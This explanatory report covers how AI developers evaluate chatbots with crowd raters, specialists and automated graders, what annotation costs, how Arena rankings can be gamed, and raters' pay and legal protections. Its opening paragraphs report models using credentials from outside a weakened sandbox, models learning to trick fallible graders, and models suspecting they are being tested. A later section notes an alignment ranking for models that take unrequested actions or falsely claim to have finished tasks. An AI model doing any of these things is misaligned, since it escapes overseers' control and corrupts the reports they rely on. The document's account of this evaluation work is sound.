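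Automated graders are faster than people and can handle more material. Nobody could read Microsoft's million conversations in a few weeks. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios to see whether Mythos 5.2 would break out of a weakened sandbox, a restricted environment for running code. The model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, down from 39% for Mythos 5.

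Developers also argue that the graders can be more accurate than people. OpenAI had people check claims that its factual grader had picked out of ChatGPT's answers, and the people agreed with the grader 75% of the time. Staff reviewed the disagreements and found that the grader had tended to find real errors that the people missed. If the grader is right in more than half of the disagreements, it is more accurate than the people. But this check can't find errors that both the grader and the people missed, or important claims that the grader failed to pick out.

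The main objection is that a model used as a grader may miss the kind of mistake that a new model tends to make, because a company's models often learn from similar data and feedback. OpenAI warns that models can learn to trick fallible graders because successful attempts earn a high reward. Models also increasingly suspect when they are being tested. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

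In February 2026, Mowshowitz argued in *Claude Opus 4.6* that Anthropic was right to release the model but that its safety process "is breaking down". He did not expect the process to give a reliable answer for Opus 5. In November he thought most of the company's decisions had been good, but he complained in his review of *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides by "vibes" whether a model has crossed a risk threshold. He wanted to know what score would have counted as too high.

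People already make the final decision on releases at Anthropic, but Mowshowitz objects that nobody outside the company can tell what would change their minds. Adding more human raters wouldn't answer that objection. Human comparisons would help more if Anthropic stated beforehand which result would delay a release.

Specialists also do most of the outside checks on the Claude models. The UK AI Security Institute, the research group METR and the firm Frontier Design, which ran an earlier exercise with the biologists, all tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before its release.

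### Which jobs are left for people

People can notice problems that nobody has written a test for. OpenAI's designers sensed that something was wrong with GPT-4o, and Microsoft's specialists found weaknesses in how GPT-5 responded to distress. Anthropic says that crowd workers do adversarial testing, which should produce such discoveries, but it doesn't credit any particular discovery to them in its cards. OpenAI doesn't say whether its 400 outside testers included any crowd workers.

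The best-documented use of crowd workers is comparing tone and harm in ordinary conversations. They compared the Constitutional AI models in 2022 and took part in the human feedback evaluations that Anthropic reported in 2024. OpenAI's contractors on Project Lily do similar work, but they rate conversations with a model already in use. OpenAI chose clinicians rather than crowd workers for conversations about mental health.

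People's preferences can also show whether a safety measure has made ordinary conversations worse. OpenAI compared responses with and without "safety summaries", part of its work on risks that become clear only over time. It found no meaningful difference in which responses users preferred in everyday chats. OpenAI describes this only as internal testing, but crowd workers could easily make the same kind of comparison.

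When two models get similar scores, somebody has to decide whether the new one is more dangerous. Anthropic did this for Opus 5 by examining what the models produced in long experiments, and for Mythos 5.1 by asking biologists who had tested both models. The published accounts of these releases don't report that a crowd comparison decided such a case. Not relying on crowd workers makes sense for weapons, but a few hundred well-designed comparisons might be enough to settle a close call about flattery or careless medical advice.

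People also have to check the automated graders. OpenAI compared an automated grader with a biosecurity expert on its questions about biological weapons, and adjusted the grading instructions after the expert's feedback. For ordinary factual claims, a crowd worker with a search engine could do much of the checking. In its card, OpenAI calls the people who did this checking "humans", which could mean crowd workers, specialists or its own staff.

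## How small evaluations differ from large outsourced annotation

Someone comparing two answers about warfarin may be one of 60 people on a panel checking a new model, one of thousands of workers producing training data, or a member of the public voting for free on a website. The three arrangements differ in size, cost, and which mistakes the developer can tolerate. The costs in this table are illustrative and based on assumptions given below.

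| | Small paid panel | Mass annotation for training | Open voting by volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Answer one question about a model | Teach a reward model what people prefer | Rank many models in public |
| Volume | Hundreds to a few thousand judgements | Thousands to more than a million | Tens of millions of votes |
| Who writes the prompts | Usually the developer | Workers, users or the developer | The voters |
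| Raters per item | Often three or more | Usually one | One |
| Tolerance for error | Low, since a few bad raters can change the result | High for random mistakes, low for habits that many workers share | High for random mistakes, low for tastes that many voters share |
| Turnaround | Hours to days | Weeks to months for a large set | Until the score settles, after at least 1,000 votes |
| Cost to the developer | About $1,600 for 1,000 pairs | About $530,000 for a million pairs | No wages, but detailed analysis costs extra |
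| Secrecy | The developer can keep everything private | Workers usually sign non-disclosure agreements | Names stay hidden until the vote, and developers receive some of the conversations |

### Outsourced labels from 2019 to 2023

OpenAI bought judgements from Scale AI workers for both training and evaluation in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), an early project on learning from people's choices. The workers read a passage from a book and four continuations by the language model GPT-2, then picked the most cheerful continuation or, in another task, the most vividly descriptive one. They also chose between summaries of news articles and Reddit posts. About 5,000 choices were enough for each style task, while the summary tasks took 60,000.

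To evaluate a finished model, the researchers compared it with a rival on 1,024 texts, asking three workers to judge each text and taking the majority choice. That makes 3,072 judgements, equal to about 5% of the training set for summaries but more than half of the training set for a style task.

In some of the experiments, the model kept learning for several days while workers rated its new samples and the researchers repeatedly retrained the reward model. According to Scale AI's *How to Label 1M Data Points/Week* (2019), OpenAI needed about 5,000 labels an hour, each within 30 minutes. Scale normally sent each task to several people and checked their work before returning the batch, but for this project it had to return each label after only one person had done the task.

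Scale AI relied on hidden test questions instead. Its most trusted workers answered a small share of the tasks, and the company used the ones they almost all agreed on to test everyone else. This worked until the descriptive task, where the right answer was usually the longest of the four options. A worker could pass the tests by always clicking the longest option, and would earn much more than someone who read all four. The company noticed that people were spending less time on each task, and added test questions where the longest option was wrong.

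OpenAI used a much smaller workforce for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes a team of about 40 contractors, hired through Scale AI and Upwork. OpenAI screened them for their ability to spot harmful outputs and their sensitivity to different groups' preferences, and worked closely with them throughout the project. The contractors wrote example answers, compared the model's answers to train the reward model, and did the main evaluations. They agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons.

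*Llama 2*, by Touvron and colleagues, describes how Meta collected more than a million comparisons in weekly batches to train its 2023 chatbot model of the same name. As the chatbot improved, new batches included answers from its latest versions to keep the reward model up to date. Ziegler and colleagues had recommended batches four years earlier because collecting labels continuously made quality control so difficult. By the time Scale identified a poor worker, some of that person's labels had already been used to train the reward model.

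### From choices to grading criteria

In 2025 and 2026, vendors such as Mercor and Surge AI were selling difficult tasks as well as comparisons. They recruit professionals to write tasks from their own field, along with criteria for grading the answers. For the warfarin question, a pharmacist might require a warning about bleeding and a suitable alternative, and deduct marks for recommending aspirin. An automated judge can then apply this rubric to every answer the model produces during training.

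A comparison records one person's opinion of two particular answers, and it becomes less useful once the model stops writing answers like them. The developer can use a pharmacist's rubric to grade thousands of answers the model writes later, and can therefore afford a much higher hourly wage. According to The Next Web (2026), Mercor's annualised revenue passed $1 billion in 2026.

A mistake in the rubric also gets repeated thousands of times. If the pharmacist forgets to mention aspirin, an answer that warns about ibuprofen and recommends aspirin instead can get full marks, and training may make such answers more common. With ordinary comparisons, a few workers might have known about aspirin and chosen the other answer. A second pharmacist should therefore review the rubric before training starts, and somebody should read a sample of the highest-scoring answers.

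### Random mistakes and shared habits

Training can tolerate a surprising number of careless choices. Suppose people who read carefully pick the better of two answers 80% of the time, but 30% of the workers click at random. The better answer then gets

$$0.7 \times 80\% + 0.3 \times 50\% = 71\%$$

of the choices. A reward model trained on them will put the better answer less far ahead than it should, but still ahead. The developer can make up for the lost precision by collecting more pairs.

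Habits that workers share are more dangerous than random errors. Suppose 40% of the workers always pick the longer answer, the other 60% pick the better answer 80% of the time, and the better answer is the shorter one. The better answer gets only 0.6 × 80% = 48% of the choices, so the reward model learns to prefer the worse one. Another million labels from the same workforce would only give a more precise estimate of the same wrong figure.

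The 2019 project had both problems. On the cheerful continuations, Scale's workers made the same choice as the researchers only 38% of the time, when chance would give 25%. The researchers agreed with each other only about 60% of the time, so much of the disagreement came from the task itself. Still, raters preferred the model trained on 5,000 of these choices to the untrained one in 88% of comparisons, and training on four times as many made no clear difference.

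More labels couldn't fix what was wrong with the summaries. Ziegler and colleagues had told workers to penalise false statements but hadn't mentioned copying, and the trained model mostly copied whole sentences from the text. Copying made it accurate, and the researchers found no false statements in 29 of 30 of its news summaries, compared with 6 of 30 for the untrained model. But workers also preferred its news summaries to human-written ones 84% of the time, and its Reddit summaries 96% of the time. The researchers suspected that some workers looked for copied sentences because that is quicker than checking the facts. OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), that the workers' preferences "did not always match our own".

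In a small evaluation, a few raters can hide the majority's preference for one model. Suppose 20 raters judge ten pairs each, and 17 of them prefer the new model 58% of the time. The other three always pick the shorter answer, which always comes from the old model in this test. The new model then wins about 99 of the 200 comparisons, so it seems no better than the old one. If 5,000 workers shared a million training comparisons equally, three such people would supply only 0.06% of them. In a team of 40, like the one OpenAI hired for InstructGPT, they would supply 7.5%.

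A small evaluation is much easier to repair than a large set of training labels. The developer can hire 20 new people and run the evaluation again the next day. If the developer discovers that its training data reflects a habit the annotators share, it may have to write new guidelines, collect new labels, and retrain both the reward model and the chatbot.

These differences also explain why training pairs usually get one rater each. With a fixed budget, having three people rate every pair means collecting a third as many pairs, and training a reward model requires varied pairs. A tutorial by Prolific similarly recommends assigning one person to each prompt when collecting example answers for training, and saving repeated judgements for later stages, where disagreement is informative. In an evaluation, three votes on a pair help show whether people find the choice easy or are divided, which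 the developer may want to know as much as the win rate.

### What the judgements cost

The following example is hypothetical. It assumes that each comparison takes two minutes and that workers earn $16 an hour, the rate Chen and colleagues paid on Prolific. It excludes platform fees, staff time, and the cost of generating the answers.

| | Evaluation | Training set |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of answers | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
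| Raters per pair | 3 | 1 |
| Judgements | 3,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Hours of work | 100 | 33,333 |
| Wages at $16 an hour | $1,600 | $533,000 |
| Wages at $100 an hour | $10,000 | $3.3 million |

Sixty raters doing 50 comparisons each could finish the evaluation in under two hours. A team of 40 working full-time would need about five months to annotate the training set.

Even light quality control on the training set is expensive. In the 2019 project, five different workers answered each question in a 5% subset so that the researchers could measure agreement. Doing the same here would add 200,000 judgements and about $107,000, enough to pay for 66 evaluations. Using three raters for every pair would bring the total cost to $1.6 million.

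The hourly rate and the reading time affect the cost most. If the answers are long reports that take 20 minutes to compare, the evaluation costs $16,000 in wages, or $100,000 with specialists at $100 an hour. A large developer can still afford that before an important release. A million such comparisons would cost more than $5 million at the lower wage and $33 million at the higher one, which is one reason to have specialists write rubrics.

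### Volunteers on Arena

Chatbot Arena collects judgements from unpaid visitors. It began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, became a company in 2025, and took the name Arena in January 2026. A visitor types any prompt and receives answers from two unnamed models. The site reveals the models' names after the visitor votes, as Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* explains. Visitors can also choose models by name, but Arena leaves those votes out of its rankings.

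Arena gives visitors free access to the latest models and collects their votes. Verdict's *Chatbot Arena secures $100m to enhance AI platform* put the total at just over three million votes in May 2025. By the end of June 2026 it had passed 82 million, from more than 700 million conversations, according to *$100M in eight months* by the company's chief executive, Angelopoulos. People evidently vote on a minority of their conversations, and those who vote may differ from those who don't.

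Investors valued the site at $600 million in May 2025 and at $1.7 billion the following January. IT之家 reported in *短短 10 个月几乎翻倍，AI 模型评测平台 Arena 估值升至 31 亿美元* that it raised another $200 million in October 2026 at a valuation of $3.1 billion. Its income comes from selling detailed evaluations to companies, including the developers it ranks. The company, then still called LMArena, named OpenAI, Google and xAI among the organisations it works with (LMArena, 2026).

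The most detailed criticism is *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), which draws on data on two million votes and 243 models. Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, which has its own models on the site, and they acknowledge this in the paper. They object most to private testing, which let developers try several unreleased versions of a model under code names and publish only the best. In March 2025, shortly before the release of Llama 4, Meta was testing 27 versions.

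Picking the best of many scores favours luck as well as quality. To show this, Singh and colleagues submitted the same Cohere model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. Arena correctly replied that the margins of error overlapped, so the difference between the scores wasn't meaningful, but a developer could still publish the higher one.

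The size of the advantage depends on how noisy the scores are. Each copy's score had a margin of error of about 20 points either way. If all 27 of Meta's versions had been equally good, with similar margins, the best score would on average have been about 20 points too high, equivalent to winning 53% of votes against an equally good rival. Simulations by Singh and colleagues suggested bigger gains, but their paper gives inconsistent figures: about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. Arena objected that they had chosen the spread of scores arbitrarily. After 50 tests with 3,000 votes, it estimates a gain of 11 points that shrinks as people vote on the released model.

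New votes remove the luck, but they don't change which version the developer chose. Arena argues that letting developers choose is good because a test should help them find their best model. But the chosen version is the one Arena's voters like best, which may not be the most accurate or the safest. Meta entered a special version of Llama 4 Maverick, and Willison (2025) quotes Arena's complaint that Meta should have made clear it was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Surge AI reports that when someone asked this version for the time, it produced bullet points, bold text and emojis without answering.

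Surge's staff reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. Surge sells expert judgements, so it has an interest in showing that volunteers get things wrong. People disagree about half the time when two answers are equally good, so the figure alone doesn't prove the voters were careless.

Singh and colleagues also found that the largest developers received far more of the site's data. They estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about 20% of it through votes involving their models. Models whose weights anyone can download together received 38.6%, close to Arena's own figure of 40.9%. Arena said that it showed the best models more often to give visitors a better experience, and that any developer could test as many versions as Arena's system had room for.

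Access to this data can help a developer prepare for the test. Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model on the same amount of data, varying the share that came from Arena. The win rate against a Llama model on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% with 70% Arena data. The score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell slightly, from 66.5% to 65.9%.

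Arena pointed out that an automated judge, not human voters, decided the ArenaHard results. The experiment therefore can't show how far the model would have risen in the real ranking. It does show that training on a site's prompts can greatly improve a model's results there without improving them on a different test. Arena says that about 70% of each month's prompts are new, which limits how much a model can gain by memorising them. But a developer can still learn what visitors tend to ask and which answers they like.

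Arena has changed some of its rules since then. Under LMArena's September 2025 policy, a privately tested model gets only a preliminary score until enough people have voted on the released version. The company also keeps a public list of retired models. Singh and colleagues had earlier counted 205 models that had almost disappeared from the votes, though the site's code listed only 47 as retired. Developers may still test several versions, and an April 2026 update kept the rule that they receive conversations from those tests.

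The main weakness of open voting for safety testing is that nobody controls the prompts. A developer that wants to know whether its new model gives better advice on medication would have to wait for visitors to ask about it, then rely on votes from people who may not be able to check the answers. In 2026 Arena added an alignment ranking, which measures whether models take actions nobody requested, attribute statements to the wrong source or falsely claim to have finished a task. Several OpenAI models came near the top of the preliminary version, according to IT之家. A visitor who sees only the final answer could easily miss all three faults, so the ranking's value depends on how Arena detects them.

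### When the judges also supplied the training data

The Bradley–Terry model gives an idea of how much a model can gain when its judges also supplied its training data. Suppose a pool of raters chooses partly by quality, $q$, and partly by a habit of its own, $b$, such as a weakness for bullet points. The log-odds that these raters prefer the newly trained model to the old one are

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{new beats old})}{P(\text{old beats new})} = \Delta q + \Delta b$$

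where $\Delta$ means the change that training produced. Training on this pool's choices tends to increase both terms. If quality rises by 0.2 and bullet points add 0.4, the same pool gives the new model a win rate of 65%, while people who don't care about bullet points give it 55%. If quality falls by 0.1 instead, the win rates are 57% and 48%, so the pool reports an improvement although the model has become worse.

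In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues called it "perilous" to have Scale's workers evaluate a model that Scale's workers had trained, because training could reward the model for exploiting quirks in the way they labelled. For example, the workers who had rewarded copying during training also preferred copied summaries in the evaluation, and their votes alone would have suggested that the model wrote better summaries than people do. The researchers published samples so that readers could judge for themselves.

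For InstructGPT, OpenAI added a second group of raters who had produced none of the training data. They also preferred its answers to those of the older GPT-3, so the original contractors' tastes didn't explain its success. But OpenAI recruited both groups through the same vendors, so the second group could have shared the first group's biases if those vendors attracted similar people or taught them similar habits. OpenAI also told its contractors to put helpfulness first during training but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, which made the evaluation a stricter test than keeping the training priorities would have.

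Independence also depends on who owns the vendor. In June 2025, Meta bought nearly half of Scale AI for about $14 billion and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Scale had worked for OpenAI, one of Meta's main competitors. Raters usually don't know which company's model they are rating, so the purchase gives them no obvious reason to favour Meta. But the vendor's managers may see a client's guidelines, its unreleased answers and the subjects on which it is buying extra data, and from these they could learn a good deal about the model's weaknesses. A vendor can also leak this information by accident. The Next Web reported that a security breach had complicated Mercor's relationship with Meta and other important clients.

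A developer can test for a shared bias by giving the same 1,000 pairs to raters from a vendor that supplied none of its training data. At the wages in the example above, this costs another $1,600. If each pool produces 1,000 independent results, a difference of more than about four percentage points between their win rates is unlikely to be due to chance. Such a difference would give the developer reason to read the answers on which the pools disagree, though it would not show which pool is right, since the new raters have habits of their own.

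## Pay, working conditions and legal protection

The $16 an hour used in the cost estimates above is an ordinary rate for a rater in the United States. Doctors and lawyers can earn several times that rate for similar work, while workers in Kenya have earned a small fraction of it.

### What raters earn

The available pay figures come from sources with very different interests. Deel, which handles hiring and payroll across borders, includes AI trainers in its annual report on global hiring, summarised in ITPro's *Global demand for this one AI role has skyrocketed 283%*. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the union AWU-CWA and the campaign group TechEquity, combines a survey of 160 data workers in the United States with 15 interviews. AWU-CWA is for people who work for Google's parent company and its contractors.

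Journalists have reported on individual contracts. In September 2025 the Guardian described conditions at GlobalLogic, which supplied people to rate answers from Google's Gemini. In January 2023 Time described conditions at Sama, whose staff in Kenya labelled harmful text for OpenAI.

| Workers | Country | Hourly pay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI trainers doing annotation (30% of those Deel counted) | Worldwide | $15 to $20 | Deel, in ITPro |
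| Better-paid AI trainers (19%) | Worldwide | $50 to $75 | Deel, in ITPro |
| AI trainers with particular expertise (6%) | Worldwide | Over $100 | Deel, in ITPro |
| Data workers in the union survey | United States | $15 (median) | AWU-CWA and TechEquity |
| Google's contracted raters | United States | From $16 for generalists and $21 for specialists | The Guardian |
| Text labellers at Sama | Kenya | About $1.30 to $2 after tax | Time |

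Deel counted more than 70,000 AI trainers, 58% of them in the United States, 7.2% in India, 4.6% in the Philippines and 1.7% in Kenya. These shares probably don't describe the whole workforce. Scale AI's platform Outlier alone has more than 900,000 freelancers, according to CNA's *Privacy group files complaints against Scale AI over alleged worker surveillance*. Even if only one in ten of them is active, Outlier has more active freelancers than Deel counted in total.

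Deel also found that male AI trainers in the United States earned a median of $50 an hour and female trainers $30. These medians don't show whether men do more of the highly paid specialist work or vendors pay women less for the same tasks.

The rate a developer pays a vendor is a poor guide to workers' pay. Time reported that OpenAI contracted to pay Sama $12.50 an hour, at least six times what the labellers took home. Sama replied that the rate also had to cover its buildings, managers and quality checks. The Kenyan workers labelled passages of text before ChatGPT's release, so their pay doesn't show what someone in Nairobi would earn today for comparing two answers.

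### From the advertised rate to the effective one

An advertised rate applies only to the hours that the vendor counts. To find out what a rater really earns, the unpaid hours have to go into the calculation too:

$$\text{effective hourly pay} = \frac{\text{rate} \times \text{paid hours}}{\text{paid hours} + \text{unpaid hours}}$$

Suppose a rater accepts work at $20 an hour and spends 30 hours a week on tasks. The table adds the unpaid time step by step.

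| What the calculation includes | Paid hours | Total hours | Effective hourly pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks only | 30 | 30 | $20.00 |
| Five hours of waiting for tasks | 30 | 35 | $17.14 |
| Two hours of unpaid training | 30 | 37 | $16.22 |
| No pay for a tenth of the task time, because of rejected work or overruns | 27 | 37 | $14.59 |

The numbers in the example are invented, but workers report every item in it. In the union survey, 66% of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% said they were paid when no tasks were available. Someone who earned the survey's median pay for its median week of 29 paid hours and waited another eight hours unpaid would average $11.76 an hour over the 37 hours. AWU-CWA and TechEquity put annual earnings at $22,620, which assumes 52 paid weeks a year.

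Several lawsuits allege that annotation companies underpaid their workers. The Los Angeles Times' *Surge AI is latest San Francisco startup accused of misclassifying its workers* (2025) covers a case in which Dominique DonJuan Cavalier II alleges that Surge AI gave annotators unpaid training and near-impossible time limits, then docked their pay. Steve McKinney, who worked for Outlier, alleges that the company promised him $25 an hour and paid only a fraction of it. Gazetteer SF's *Scale AI gets hit with another labor lawsuit* reports that a third plaintiff, Chloe Agape, alleges that Scale AI stopped paying for a task once its allotted time ran out and that its tracking software didn't count meetings or phone calls.

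These are allegations, and Scale AI has called such claims inaccurate. In Reuters' *Scale AI rejects claims it illegally surveils AI-training workers*, the company said workers know their pay rates before they accept a task, and the rates depend on skills, the project and location. But workers still can't calculate their effective pay in advance, because it also depends on how long they wait for the next task and whether the vendor accepts their work.

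### Why people take the work

Many people still want these jobs. Scale AI told Gazetteer SF that the feedback it receives from workers is "overwhelmingly positive" and that they value flexible earning opportunities. The company has an interest in saying this, but the union's report also describes how workers value flexible and accessible work. Someone who cares for a relative or can't travel may prefer $15 an hour at home to a better-paid job with fixed shifts.

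Specialists can earn good money. Bianet describes workers including laid-off professionals, underemployed writers, recent graduates with advanced degrees and people with full-time jobs who do this work in the evening. "Victoria", a communications freelancer who turned to a platform after her main client cut its budget, enjoyed watching her wages add up on a dashboard in real time. The project's client later cut the time allowed for each task and withheld pay for overruns, while the number of workers on the project tripled.

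Flexibility also depends on the supply of tasks. Thomas Le Bonniec, who spent two years studying Outlier for the research collective DiPLab, told CNA, "You work when the platform wants you to and there are tasks available." Unlike people earning a few extra dollars, those who pay rent with the money can't ignore a quiet week and have to keep checking for tasks. In the union survey, 86% of respondents worried about meeting their financial responsibilities, and a quarter relied on public assistance.

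The survey can't show how common these problems are across the industry, since the 160 people who answered the union's questions may be unhappier than average. Scale AI's feedback may have the opposite bias, because people who have left the platform or lost their accounts are less likely to send any.

### How pay and time limits affect the ratings

Poor conditions can also make an evaluation less accurate. Suppose a vendor expects a comparison to take five minutes and pays a flat $2, or $24 an hour. A rater who spends eight minutes looking up whether warfarin and ibuprofen interact earns only $15 an hour. Another who picks the longer answer after two minutes earns $60 an hour, provided a new task is always waiting. Paying for the time used would remove the reward for rushing, but if payment stops after five minutes, the careful rater still works three minutes unpaid.

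Bonuses can make this worse. According to Le Bonniec, who cited interviews with workers, Outlier has offered $100 to $200 for completing 200 tasks in 24 hours. Somebody who worked for 12 of those hours would have 3.6 minutes per task. A worker with 20 tasks and one hour left would have three minutes for each, and could lose the whole bonus by taking longer to compare two long answers about medication.

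The evidence that raters feel this pressure comes mainly from their own reports. Among surveyed workers whose tasks came with an estimated completion time, more than half felt that the estimate was often too short for accurate work. 87% of respondents said they regularly received tasks they lacked adequate training for. These answers suggest a likely source of error but don't measure how many wrong choices it causes.

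There is less direct evidence from observed behaviour of how much a time limit affects safety comparisons. The Scale AI workers who clicked the longest option in 2019 were responding to pay, but their behaviour doesn't show the effect of a time limit. The three-minute story task by Wen and colleagues doesn't show it either, because they didn't give a second group more time with the same answers.

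A developer could measure this effect fairly cheaply by taking 300 pairs of answers that a pharmacist had already judged and randomly assigning raters a limit of two minutes or ten. With 300 independent judgements in each group, a gap in accuracy of more than about seven percentage points would probably not be due to chance. The developer should also check whether the shorter limit changes the win rate, because rushed raters may all favour the same model if it writes longer or more confident answers.

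Raters who don't know how the vendor calculates their quality score can't tell whether a low score came from carelessness or from an honest disagreement with the majority. When the score also decides who gets more work, their safest strategy is to guess what most people would choose. The union's report lists unclear evaluation metrics and loss of access to work among the problems data workers face.

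Suppose 60% of raters prefer a cautious model and 40% prefer a more detailed one. If a quarter of the second group vote with the majority to protect their accounts, the cautious model's win rate rises from 60% to 70%. Agreement between raters rises too, which hides the distortion.

Close monitoring may also push people towards conventional behaviour. In October 2026 the privacy group noyb filed five complaints about Outlier in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria. The group alleges that up to 19 trackers follow workers and record keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. DiPLab found that the resulting file could be turned into a video of the whole session. Workers also had to submit identity documents and videos of their faces.

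Scale AI called the claims unfounded. It told Reuters that it uses standard tools to verify identities, prevent fraud and pay people accurately, and that on certain projects workers opt into a separate tool that records time and screen activity. Some checking is reasonable, since a worker may be pasting every pair into a chatbot. But someone who stops to think about a difficult answer doesn't type or move the mouse, and software that tracks activity could record this as idle time.

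Better pay and more reading time add little to the cost of a small evaluation. Raising pay from $16 to $25 an hour would add $900 to the 1,000-pair evaluation in the earlier example, compared with $300,000 for the million-pair training set. Doubling the reading time from two minutes to four would add $1,600 at the original wage. A company deciding whether to release a model can easily afford either change, so it has little excuse for collecting rushed judgements.

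### Reading disturbing material

Raters who compare the safety of two models often have to read the answers the developer is worried about. Comparison makes this worse because each task shows them two potentially harmful answers instead of one. If 10% of the pairs in a 1,000-pair evaluation contain graphic material and three people judge each pair, raters will encounter it 300 times in total.

In January 2025, contractors sued Scale AI over this kind of work. They alleged that they had to view "depraved images" and other distressing content, and that some developed post-traumatic stress disorder and other psychological problems. According to Gazetteer SF, they also alleged that the company gave them no mental health support. In the union survey, only 23% of respondents had health insurance through their employer.

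*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes Anthropic's precautions for workers in an early adversarial testing project. The researchers warned workers about the material before they started, told them to choose topics within their own limits, and suggested wellbeing exercises. The workers Anthropic hired through Upwork to review the conversations earned an hourly wage with no quota, so they could take breaks without losing money.

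The researchers also surveyed the workers' mood, and the responses were mostly positive. This is encouraging, but people who found the work upsetting may have left early, and those who stayed were giving their answers to the company that paid them. The workers also wrote the prompts themselves, so they had some control over what they would see. Warnings are more important for raters who receive a fixed list of prompts, because they don't have that control.

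Two studies from 2025 looked at how such warnings work in practice. For *Locating Risk*, Qian and colleagues interviewed 23 people who design crowd tasks at universities and companies, and found that designers need more help recognising and explaining risks to workers' wellbeing. For *Worker Discretion Advised*, the team held design sessions with 29 task designers, workers and platform representatives to learn what each group wanted from a warning system and where those wishes conflicted.

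Workers can better decide whether to accept a task if the developer names the sensitive subjects, estimates how many of the pairs contain them and states whether there are images, rather than warning vaguely of "sensitive content". Workers should also be able to skip a pair without losing pay or lowering their score, because otherwise a warning mainly protects the developer.

Letting raters skip graphic answers can bias the result, because those who skip may be the strictest judges. Suppose 30 out of 100 raters skip an answer, and 90% of them would have called it unsafe. If 60% of the other 70 call it unsafe, the developer records 60% instead of the 69% that the whole group would have given. The developer should report how many people skipped each type of content instead of pressing them to continue. An automated judge can also handle the most graphic pairs, with people checking a small sample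 of its verdicts.

### What developers promise and disclose

Anthropic states in its system cards that it works only with platforms that share its belief in "fair and ethical compensation" and safe workplace practices. Its vendor contracts include a clause on wellness standards, which Stanford CRFM quotes in its 2025 transparency report. The clause requires anyone supplying crowd work to meet the "minimum expectations" in these standards, but only to "consider implementing" the best practices, so a vendor can comply without adopting any best practice. The quoted passages don't explain how Anthropic checks compliance.

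Stanford CRFM gave Anthropic no point for disclosing labour practices. To earn the point, a developer has to state workers' pay in dollars or local currency, name any country where at least 25% of the workers live and describe their protections. The assessors found significant information about protections but nothing about pay. Without a figure, outsiders cannot judge whether the pay is fair.

A developer earns the point for being open, not for treating workers well. One that published a wage of $2 an hour could earn it, and so could one that admitted it did not know how its vendors treat workers. The question is also limited to people who produce data for building a model, so a developer could answer it fully without mentioning a panel hired only to evaluate the finished version.

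Academic researchers often publish what they pay workers, as Chen and colleagues did. A developer could do the same in a system card without revealing anything about its model. The most useful figure would be workers' hourly pay in each country, counting waiting and training time, since the rate in the vendor's contract can be several times higher.

### The European directive

Most of the legal disputes concern whether a rater is an employee or an independent contractor. Employees usually get a minimum wage, paid leave and sick pay, while contractors have to negotiate their own terms, which is hard for someone who receives tasks from an app.

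The European Union adopted its Platform Work Directive in 2024 and gave member states until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. Arthur Cox's *The EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) explains that the directive covers platforms that organise paid work at a customer's request, operate at least partly online and use automated systems to monitor workers or make decisions. These include platforms for remote micro-tasks as well as for taxis and food delivery. The rules apply to work done in the EU, wherever the company is based, so an American vendor has to follow them for a rater in Milan. Raters in Nairobi aren't covered, even if they work for a European developer.

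If the facts show that a platform directs and controls the work, the law presumes that the worker is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. The Legal 500's *The EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) notes that actual practice counts for more than the wording of the contract, and that the relevant facts include automated monitoring. A vendor that sets strict time limits, tracks mouse movements and removes people with low scores could struggle to argue that its raters run their own businesses. For contracts already in place on 2 December, the presumption applies only from that date.

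The directive also limits management by software, and these rules cover genuinely self-employed people as well as employees. Platforms have to explain how automated systems monitor and evaluate workers. They can't process data about a worker's emotional or psychological state, or let an algorithm dismiss someone. A rater who loses their account after a low score could ask for an explanation and a review by a person. This could also improve evaluations, because people who can challenge a removal have less reason to copy the majority.

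444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (2026), citing EUobserver, reported that only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia had met the deadline for implementing the EU directive on platform work. Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers an employment status, while Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had put parts of the directive into effect. About ten other states had finished consultations with unions and employers or published work plans.

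According to Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026), eight countries, including Germany, hadn't published a draft law by late November, and France's labour minister had admitted that the country would be late. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* reported that the European Commission urged member states on deadline day to act "swiftly, fully and effectively". The Commission can take late governments to the EU's Court of Justice, which fined Germany €34 million in 2025 for delays with a different directive. Employers' groups have asked the Commission to rewrite parts of the new rules.

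The delay matters because a directive binds governments, and a worker generally can't enforce it against a private company until national law implements it. A rater in Slovakia can now use the new rules, while one in Germany must mostly rely on older employment law. The complaints against Outlier don't depend on the directive, since EU data protection law already applies in all four countries.

### The international convention

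In June 2026 the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations labour agency, adopted Convention No. 193, the first global treaty on platform work, by 406 votes to 8 with 36 abstentions. Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) reports that the convention covers online work such as data labelling and content moderation, so it should cover people who compare chatbot answers through a platform.

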